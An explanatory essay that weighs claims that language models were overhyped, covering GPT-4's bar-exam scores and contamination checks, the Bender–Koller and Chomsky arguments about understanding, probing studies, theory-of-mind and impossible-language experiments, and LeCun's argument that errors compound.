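The 15th percentile for writing is the most striking figure and the least reliable. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed. Strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays, so some new lawyers had scored below 135, and GPT-4's true rank among them was probably a little higher.

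GPT-4's score on the written half of the bar exam may be too generous. Official graders are trained, use a detailed rubric for each question, and first practise on 30 essays until they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that state bars publish without saying what marks they received. The two graders also knew that they were marking a machine. Katz and colleagues wrote that they had tried to be strict, and that outside lawyers who saw samples gave the same marks or higher. If the written score was just nine points too high, correcting it would move GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that half, though it would still pass the exam comfortably.

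Martínez had no such doubts about the multiple-choice score. He ran the questions 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. He also found that the score depended a good deal on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply told to answer the question, which put it in the 64th percentile of first-time test takers, and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored prompt, which put it in the 87th.

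Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism and called the 90th percentile conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, during which law students seem to have learned less. Neither reason justifies using the February chart. Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic, and strict marking would justify raising GPT-4's score, not comparing it mainly with people who had just failed. However, their draft was mainly about the score and mentioned percentiles only in a footnote, and they planned to clear up public misunderstandings in the final version.

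Another reason to discount the percentile, whatever the comparison group, is that the bar exam is pass or fail, so candidates gain little by scoring far above the pass mark. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that Martínez compared this with a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. Someone who trains only to meet that standard may be capable of a much faster mile.

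GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is still impressive. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers, so by his own figures GPT-4 gained 60 percentile points in one generation of models.

### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised two other objections in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil, their newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI. The first was contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, where many old exams are available, and a model can score well on questions it has memorised without being able to answer new ones.

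Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence of memorisation came from programming. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different weeks of 2021, the year in which GPT-4's training data ended. The model regularly solved those from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. Easy problems don't become much harder in a week, so it had almost certainly memorised solutions, at least in part. When they gave it only the title of a problem, it linked to the right contest, though it got the round number wrong by one.

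This didn't inflate the Codeforces rating in OpenAI's table, because OpenAI had used recent contests. But it made people wonder about the other exams, for which OpenAI relied on the following check:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the exam question and from the training data.
2. Pick three random strings of 50 characters from the question.
3. Count the question as contaminated if any of the three appears in the training data.
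4. Recalculate the exam score without the contaminated questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this check can miss a question if its names and numbers have been changed. OpenAI admitted that small differences could hide a match. It also didn't check the data from RLHF, a later stage of training, though that dataset was far smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to measure how similar two texts are in meaning, but conceded that someone would still have to choose the cutoff.

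OpenAI concluded that contamination had made little difference, since removing the flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them. Oddly, GPT-4 did worse on the flagged questions in the LSAT. The check flagged 39% of the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 got 64% of these right, compared with 84% of the rest. Seeing a question in training may not have helped much, or the flagged questions may have been harder. The check may also have been bad at identifying which questions were in the training data, in which case we could learn little about memorisation by removing the flagged ones.

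Contamination seemed least likely on the bar exam. OpenAI's check flagged none of its questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the bar exam appeared to be the only one prepared afresh. The details in Katz and colleagues' paper support this only for the written half, whose questions came from July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's training data ended. The multiple-choice half used official questions from earlier exams, and anyone can buy them. Sellers try to keep these questions off the internet, but copies circulate.

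GPT-4 did much better on the older half of the exam than on the recent half, as one would expect if it had seen some of the older questions. A more ordinary explanation is that it was worse at writing essays. OpenAI's check flagged 92% of the AP English Literature exam as contaminated, and GPT-4 still scored 2 out of 5.

A model that had only memorised answers should also fail when someone changes the wording of a question. In February 2023 Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, altered details of a business-school exam question in a way that would not confuse a person, and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got it wrong. Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter gave Mitchell's version to GPT-4 and reported that it answered correctly every time. This was only one question and not a careful experiment, but GPT-4 seems to have depended less on exact wording than GPT-3.5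 did.

### Whether the exam measures the same thing in a machine

Narayanan and Kapoor's second and more important objection was that even if GPT-4 had never seen any of the questions, we could learn very little from its score about how it would do as a lawyer. They borrowed this objection from the linguist Emily Bender, who said that tests designed for people lack *construct validity* when a machine takes them, meaning that they don't measure the quality they are supposed to measure.

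The bar exam doesn't test most of what a lawyer does, and for people it doesn't need to, because the abilities tend to go together. Someone who can apply contract law to an invented dispute can usually also read a client's contract, notice that a page is missing and ask for it. Long experience with people supports this inference, but in 2023 we had almost no such experience with language models. The exam also rewards knowledge of legal rules, which gives an advantage to a model trained on a vast amount of text. Martínez made a similar point when he said that GPT-4 was in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open.

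Many results suggested that a model could have one ability but lack another that usually goes with it in people. Heaven (2023) reports in *Large language models aren't people* that the psychologist Taylor Webb found GPT-3 better than a group of undergraduates on some puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests. Webb had written new puzzles so that the model could not have seen them. Yet when he asked it how to move gumballs from one bowl to another with a cardboard tube and a few other objects, which children manage easily, it proposed elaborate nonsense. Mitchell asked GPT-4 how to stack a marshmallow, a toothpick, a full glass of water and a bowl of pudding, and it proposed balancing the glass on the marshmallow. Researchers had the same argument over tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe.

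The objection is right that passing a human exam doesn't show that GPT-4 would be a good lawyer. But it applies equally to the weak results in OpenAI's table, which can't show that the model would be a bad novelist or programmer. The objection also doesn't show that GPT-4 was only reciting. The questions were recent, and the performance tests are set in imaginary states with their own laws, where candidates must use the materials supplied and ignore what they know of real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this, but it mostly kept to the materials, and they gave it 4.2 and 4.1 out of 6. It worked out, for example, that a court could annul a marriage without having any power over the couple's property in another state. Such tasks are closer to a junior lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions are.

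GPT-4 also made mistakes that would matter to a client. On the essays, it was wrong about who should inherit the assets of an invalid trust, and it answered a question about a federal court's jurisdiction incorrectly. Katz and colleagues noted that candidates who pass also make errors, but they recommended in 2024 that people check the output of any legal application because GPT-4 could invent sources and misread facts.

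### Unpublished problems in 2026

A better test would use unpublished questions taken from the work itself. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) come close to this for theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for 50 problems related to current research, each with a checkable answer that was hard to guess and, as far as they knew, not publicly available. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but physicists from neighbouring fields would need much longer.

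In one problem, an agent has to take a published calculation about black strings, which are stretched-out relatives of black holes, and redo it with one fewer dimension. It must recognise which calculation the question refers to, adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and avoid the points where the solution breaks down. One of the physicists who did the original calculation needed about a day for this.

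OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run programs, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without the web, it got 92%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, got 54% with the web and 50% without it.

Removing web access had little effect, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. The model seems to have needed both memorisation and reasoning, since it had to know the old calculation and then do a new one. In 2023 people often treated the two as rival explanations of a good score. Leakage is possible, because some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own answers, but it would have to be very extensive to explain a score of 98%. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models do well only on questions they have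 seen.

It also narrows the gap between the test and the job, but only for part of the job. Chandra and colleagues chose problems that require known techniques and little originality. Physicists must also construct theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations, and agents have yet to make a notable breakthrough in physics on their own. In mathematics, however, they have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Contamination can't explain those results, because there were no existing solutions to leak.

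Law is harder to test this way. A program can check a number, but a good legal memo has no single correct answer, and much of its value depends on what the client needed to know. So the physics result, though strong, applies only loosely to legal work. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that researchers should stop comparing professionals with bots and instead study professionals who use them, as the first productivity trials were already doing.

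## Chomsky, Bender and the dispute over whether language models understand

When some of the best-known critics of 2023 called language models overhyped, they meant that the models do not understand the text they process and produce. They thought the way developers build the models showed this, so no exam score could have persuaded them. Their opponents also argued from principle, but both sides made some testable claims, which researchers have since tested.

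Mitchell and Krakauer reduced the dispute to three possible answers:

1. Language models are not the kind of thing that can understand. They link words to other words, whereas understanding links words to experience of the world, so it is a category error even to talk of their understanding.
2. Language models build something like the concepts that people think with, even without physical experience, and larger models may build better ones.
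3. Language models have no such concepts, but their vast store of statistical correlations does the same job, and perhaps deserves to count as a new, non-human form of understanding.

High test scores don't establish whether language models understand. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which did almost as well as people on a benchmark of short arguments. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote because nobody should lose full citizenship for life over a car stolen at 17. The model has to choose which statement fits this argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it is not. Researchers found that words such as "not" in the two statements helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the items so that these cues no longer helped, BERT did little better than random guessing.

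Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that tests given to much larger models contain similar cues that nobody has noticed. They may well be right about some tests, but nobody can check the claim that an undiscovered cue explains every success.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

The best-known argument for the first answer comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish form, meaning the marks or sounds that anyone can observe, from communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. They define meaning as a relation between the two:

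M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use expression e to convey intent i. To understand e is to work out i. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning connects language to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn the connection.
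4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller support the third premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

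The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that, and A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus has no useful advice to give. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier replies made sense only because A supplied their meaning.

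The story is persuasive partly because the octopus has seen only two people's chatter. A large language model has been trained on countless descriptions of how ropes stretch and what bears do. Bender and Koller answered that the amount of text is irrelevant, since people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That answer assumes the octopus can only memorise. A learner that picks up general rules doesn't need a stored reply for every message, just as a child who has learned addition can do sums they haven't seen before.

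They also gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", but this prediction failed in 2020, when GPT-3, another model trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers.

Bender and Koller limited their octopus argument to systems trained only to predict text, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover ChatGPT. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from data that pairs text with something else. The people who ranked ChatGPT's replies gave it information about what users wanted, and GPT-4 also learned from images. Nobody knows how much this changed what the models learned, but a critic who applies the argument to a 2023 chatbot has to show that it changed very little.

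Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They meant that a language model stitches together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Their paper was mainly about risks, such as environmental damage, hidden biases and deception. Days after ChatGPT's launch, Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke has a point, though it is no evidence that ChatGPT understands anything. The fact that a model just predicts the next word doesn't rule out understanding unless we already know that a predictor can't understand.

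### The Chomsky essay

Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist alive, attacked the models from another direction. In March 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay for the New York Times, granted that chatbots could help with programming or suggest rhymes, but denied that they were intelligent. In outline:

1. Intelligence requires explanation, which means saying what could not be the case as well as what is.
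2. People can explain because their minds limit which possibilities they seriously consider. An inborn "universal grammar", for example, limits the languages that a child can learn.
3. ChatGPT and similar programs have no such limits. They learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily, and can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round.
4. So they can describe and predict, but they cannot explain, and they are not intelligent.

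In one example from Chomsky and colleagues, "The apple falls" is a description and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. Another example is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought that a program might take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something.

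They reported no test of either example. Readers soon typed them into chatbots, and many posted answers that gave the correct meaning of the sentence or explained the apple's fall by gravity. Such screenshots are more evidence than the essay offered, but they are still weak, since people post the striking ones and models trained after March 2023 may have had the essay in their training data.

Later critics have needed stranger sentences to test the models. Murphy and colleagues asked models to pretend that "glart" is both a kind of alien and a word for pleasing, and then to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, admit that as professional linguists they weren't sure how to answer. They put the question to recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude and found the replies "linguistically excellent".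 Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer, with the caveat that the answer might change if the one being pleased were the subject of the verb.

The only exchange with ChatGPT in the essay is about ethics. Watumull asked whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for people. ChatGPT summarised both sides and, when pressed for its own view, replied that it had none. Chomsky and colleagues compared this to "the banality of evil". But OpenAI had trained the chatbot to avoid taking sides, so the reply is better evidence about the company than about whether the model could form a moral view. Chomsky and colleagues partly acknowledged this when they wrote that ChatGPT's programmers had crudely restricted it.

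Like language models, people can learn what flat-earthers believe. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) makes a similar reply about impossible concepts, which models can learn to use, but so can people, who can invent a word for anything. The claim that these systems can't say what could not be the case now looks wrong, because a mathematical proof establishes what could not be the case, and AI agents have since proved important theorems.

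### Meaning as a role among other words

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject Bender and Koller's first premise. They argue that much of a word's meaning is its conceptual role, or how it relates to other words and thoughts. For example, nobody has touched the square root of two, but people understand it by knowing that it is a number, that multiplying it by itself gives two, and that it is not a fraction. A text can spell out all of these connections among ideas. One group quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer holds that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way.

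Text conveys the meaning of some words better than others. Mitchell and Krakauer mention "tickle", which people understand partly because they have bodies and have felt one. A model could learn that tickling makes people laugh and that few people can tickle themselves, but still lack whatever the sensation adds. This suggests that understanding comes in parts, and that text supplies more of it for arithmetic and contract law than for tickling.

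Hinton argued in 2023 that a system trained to predict the next word has to understand what came before it to do so really well. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. The next word is the name, and following the plot helps a great deal in predicting it.

The argument shows that training rewards understanding wherever understanding improves prediction, but not that training produces understanding. A network may predict almost as well by using a simpler shortcut, as BERT did by relying on the word "not". Hinton's opponents make the opposite mistake when they infer that what the network learns must be simple because its task is simple. Futrell and Mahowald call this the "String Statistics Strawman". People learn to speak from sound waves, but that doesn't mean they can represent only sounds.

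### Othello-GPT and how a probe works

Researchers can look for understanding inside a network. The standard example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of Othello moves. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top-ranked next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times. Memory can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still almost always chose legal moves in games that began that way.

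To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they used probes. A probe is a small, separate program that tries to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes its input. It works like this:

1. Feed the network many games and record its activations after each move.
2. Label each record with the true state of one square: black, white or empty.
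3. Train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone.
4. Test the probe on games that it has not seen.

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers set by training the probe, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for the three states. Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly, but slightly more complex ones got only about 2% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when applied to an untrained copy of the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", presumably because the network predicts moves for both players in turn.

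This matters because a complex probe might compute the board position from a record of the moves, while a linear probe can do little more than extract information that is already there. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might never use it.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that could never arise in a real game. This is strong evidence that the network used its representation of the board.

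How far the result extends to language is less clear, because a list of Othello moves fixes the board completely, while text about the world is partial and often false. Bender and Koller could add that representing a board position inside a network does not connect it to a physical board. They had doubted that a model trained only on code could learn what the code does, but conceded that examples of inputs and outputs would supply part of the missing connection. In a later experiment closer to this case, researchers at MIT trained a small model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by such examples, and found that its activations tracked what the programs did.

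Researchers have since done similar work on full-sized language models. In 2025 Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that requires two steps. Activity representing Texas appeared inside the model before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced this with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that it had used the intermediate step in this case. The model was less accurate when asked how it had added two numbers. It said it had carried the one, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

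Other results concern grammar, Chomsky's own subject. English speakers turn "The man who is tall can swim" into a question by moving "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front, rather than "is", the first auxiliary in the sentence. Linguists take this as a sign that people represent sentences as phrases inside phrases. Futrell and Mahowald report that networks in a 2018 study learned the wrong rule, based on word order, but that in 2025 other researchers found that networks learned the right one from the same data when given a more realistic training task. They also cite experiments in which models use such structures internally, including some of the same ones for different languages. But they concede that the models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do.

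In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reviewed this kind of work, which has found neurons that respond to particular concepts and circuits that carry out several steps of reasoning. They think these methods are still far from explaining everything a model does. For some tasks, there is now good evidence for the second of Mitchell and Krakauer's three answers. For many others the third may be right, and one model could easily use a concept for one question and a shortcut for the next.

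### The theory-of-mind tests of 2023

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test children's theory of mind, their ability to work out what others believe. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave, then sees the object moved. A child who expects the person to look in the new place has not separated the person's belief from the facts. Children usually start to pass between ages four and six.

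In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that the November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of theory-of-mind tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in the model as a by-product of learning language.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks by making small changes to the tasks. In one common task, a person finds a bag full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and so should believe that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed there was chocolate inside. It also failed several other variations of this kind. Ullman concluded that whatever was inside the models was "probably not Theory-of-Mind".

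Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used a much stricter test. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each came in eight versions, including ones in which the person's belief is true, and a model had to get all eight right to earn credit. The GPT-3.5 model that had scored 93% scored 20% on this test, so Ullman was right about the model he tested, and the original claim was badly inflated. But GPT-4, the next model, scored 75%, about the level of six-year-olds.

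Later studies, which Keller and Eisenmann summarise, give a mixed picture of GPT-4:

- Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that it matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at recognising irony, but they took their tasks from earlier papers that it had probably read.
- Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote new tasks, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on all of them.
- Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) asked what one character believes that another believes. GPT-4 passed the standard version of this test, but large models did not always pass when the wording changed.

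Pi and colleagues (2025) examined why models fail Ullman's alterations. Many of the errors disappeared once the question stated that the person could see what was in the transparent bag. The models had apparently lacked a fact about transparency that toddlers understand without being told, rather than the ability to represent a belief. This is a good defence of the models' theory of mind, but it also partly supports critics such as LeCun, who thought that text alone teaches too little about the physical world.

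### Languages that no one could learn

Chomsky's claim about impossible languages was the most testable part of the essay. In this debate, an impossible language is one that breaks the principles shared by all human languages. One example is a language that marks a verb by adding a syllable exactly four words later, because human grammars work with phrases and do not count words. Chomsky and his colleagues supported the claim by linking to a single 2020 study, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained an older type of network on unnatural languages such as partly reversed English.

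Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested it on the type of network that ChatGPT uses. They altered English text in a dozen or so ways, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version, and compared how well the models learned. The usual measure is perplexity. A model's surprisal at a word w is

S(w) = −log₂ p(w | the words before it)

and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

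The models learned ordinary English most easily and had the most trouble with randomly shuffled sentences, followed by sentences shuffled in a fixed but arbitrary pattern for each length. Kallini and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn impossible languages as well as natural ones. But reversed English and languages with counting rules were nearly as easy as their controls. In a closer test, the models learned where the verb markers belonged under a counting rule, though more slowly and less well.

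Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same results. Random shuffles have no structure to learn, and a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once, so any learner would find both hard. The important finding, they argue, is that the models learned some impossible languages almost as easily as English.

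The two sides are testing different claims. Chomsky's wording suggests that models learn *every* impossible language as easily as a natural one, and Kallini and colleagues refuted that claim. But his argument needs only the claim that models lack the particular limits that people have, and a few easily learned impossible languages are enough to support that.

Experiments with more languages have mostly weakened Kallini and colleagues' case. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, tested 12 languages and found that nearly every one was easier to learn than its own shuffled versions. The exception was Italian, which was no easier than a version with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped. But English shuffled in groups of three tokens was easier than normal Russian, Turkish or Arabic, so no single threshold of difficulty separates possible languages from impossible ones.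 Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested nine languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version as easily as the real one.

Whatever preference the models do have may come from distance. In human languages, words that help to predict each other tend to be close together, and shuffling separates them. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated this effect with artificial languages of six symbols, in which the nearest k symbols reveal nothing at all about the next one:

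I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k

W is the next symbol, Cₙ is the n symbols just before it, and I is the information that one gives about the other. GPT-2 learned all these languages almost perfectly, for every k from 1 to 8, but it took longer as k grew. Models may share a preference for nearby clues with people, whose memory fades, but that preference is far from a universal grammar.

Model size also matters. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 with much larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on each altered language than on matching ordinary English. The second and third models have 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

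| Altered English | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed from a random point onwards | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker moved four words later | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that Chomsky was roughly right about large models, but for a reason he would dislike. They think large models learn strange grammars because they are good at extracting meaning. It is at least as likely that their large models learned these grammars because they had already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text before seeing the altered text, so they only had to learn a code for a language they had already learned. Most of the improvement also comes between GPT-2 and the smallest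 Qwen model, and making Qwen 28 times larger adds rather little.

Nobody has raised a child on reversed English, so the claim that people cannot learn such languages is partly an inference from their absence. If Chomsky is right that language models learn these impossible languages easily, then the models are poor guides to how children learn. That would be an important result for linguistics, but it would not show that the models fail to understand English. A person with an unusual gift for learning backwards languages could still understand ordinary ones.

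### The objections that have not moved

Some researchers have tried to make the whole question testable by defining understanding as performance. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, say that a system understands a subject if it meets two conditions on questions drawn at random from that subject. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. With the thresholds they suggest as examples, the conditions are:

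- average score ≥ 0.7
- probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ 0.001

The second condition reflects a common intuition that someone who really understands arithmetic might make a mistake but would not say that three plus five is a fish. Checking it takes many questions. A system that gives ridiculous answers once in 1,000 times has a 0.999ⁿ chance of getting through n questions without one, and this falls below 5% only after about 3,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the models of 2024 failed in every demanding subject. A better model could pass under their definition, but the physics test on which GPT-6 Astra got 98% is far too short to show whether one has.

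A critic who thinks understanding requires sensation, or an intention to communicate, has no reason to accept this definition. Futrell and Mahowald find it hard to believe that a system capable of long, coherent conversations understands nothing. Their opponents can reply with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. No test score or probe can settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree about how the system behaves.

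Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that form alone cannot teach meaning. They noted that some systems were learning to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no example translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever became as accurate as those trained on examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added, however, that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. This reply is consistent, but it makes understanding much less important to anyone deciding whether to rely on a translation.

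## LeCun's argument that errors accumulate

Yann LeCun was one of the best-qualified people to call chatbots overhyped. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for the neural-network research behind chatbots, and in 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building its own language models. He argued that ChatGPT was not new and that language models would not lead to human-level AI. He supported the second claim with a one-line mathematical argument whose premises can be checked one by one.

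### How new ChatGPT was

In January 2023, on a video call with journalists and executives, a New York Times reporter asked LeCun whether the public would ever associate Meta's AI lab with breakthroughs as it did OpenAI. LeCun replied that ChatGPT was "well put together" but that its techniques were "not particularly innovative". His reasons, according to ZDNet's report, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*, were that Bengio had built a neural language model about 20 years earlier and that half a dozen startups had much the same technology as OpenAI. He compared ChatGPT to the self-driving car that won a famous race in 2005, which was excellent engineering based on familiar science.

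He was right about the techniques. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI itself had been tuning models on human feedback before ChatGPT. AI researchers generally agreed with LeCun, according to Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'*

But LeCun also said that OpenAI was not particularly ahead of other labs, which looked doubtful after GPT-4 came out in March and Google didn't introduce a rival until December. Shared techniques also don't guarantee equally good products. In late 2022 Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model for science, and Carpenter recalls that the company took it down after three days because the model was so biased and uninformed. LeCun joked on the call that Google and Meta had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up".

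### The off-ramp

LeCun made his second complaint on Twitter on 4 February 2023, in a thread that began "On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp". He added that models that only react by predicting the next word "can neither plan nor reason". His criticism was narrower than the opening line suggests, because he thought that transformers pretrained on large amounts of data would clearly be part of the solution, inside a larger system that could plan and learn how the world works.

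LeCun still thought the models had some uses. In an interview with TIME that year, he admitted that how well they worked had surprised him and others in the field. His slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), list first drafts, stylistic polishing and help with code among the things language models are good for, and facts, reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things they are bad for.

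### The formula

LeCun presented his mathematical argument in March 2023, in his opening statement at a debate on whether language models need sensory experience to understand anything. The debate was held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. The argument applies to autoregressive models.

Imagine all possible answers to a question as a branching tree, in which each token is a choice of branch and some of the paths are correct answers. Let e be the probability that the next token takes the model off every correct path. The model stays on a correct path with probability 1 − e. To write a correct answer of n tokens, it has to do this n times in a row, so

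P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e = 0.01, meaning the model gets about 99 tokens in 100 right, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 500-token answer, roughly a page of prose, is correct less than 1% of the time.

| Chance of error per token (e) | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
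| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 37% |

An answer is as likely to be right as wrong at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, so halving the error rate e only doubles that length. In tweets collected on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs inevitably err"), LeCun acknowledged that training could reduce e but insisted that it could not eliminate the problem. In his slides, he concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

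### The premises

The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind it: errors are independent, e is the same for every token, and the model cannot undo an error.

The formula doesn't require errors to be independent if e is defined as the chance of an error at a token when every earlier token is correct. But e must then be the same at every token and for every question, and it clearly isn't. Suppose a model never errs on half of the questions and errs on 2% of tokens on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, for which the formula gives less than a 1% chance of a correct 500-token answer, but the model would answer about half of the questions correctly.

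The error rate also varies within an answer. After "the United States of", the model is very unlikely to get the next token wrong. If it could plausibly make a mistake on only 20 of an answer's 500 tokens, and it gets each of those wrong 1% of the time, the whole answer is correct 82% of the time.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the least plausible of the three. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, then corrects it to 102. The user still gets the right answer. If the model corrects 99% of its errors, e effectively falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of a correct 500-token answer rises from under 1% to about 95%.

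Catching slips immediately only postpones the decline, since at 50,000 tokens the figure is below 1% again. It matters a great deal whether the model can also go back to a mistake that it missed at first. Let s be the probability that the work is sound after a given step, and c the chance at each step that unsound work gets repaired. Then

s(next) = (1 − e)·s + c·(1 − s)

Over many steps, this settles at c/(c + e). With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, that is about 91%, however long the answer becomes. So LeCun's conclusion depends on c being close to zero.

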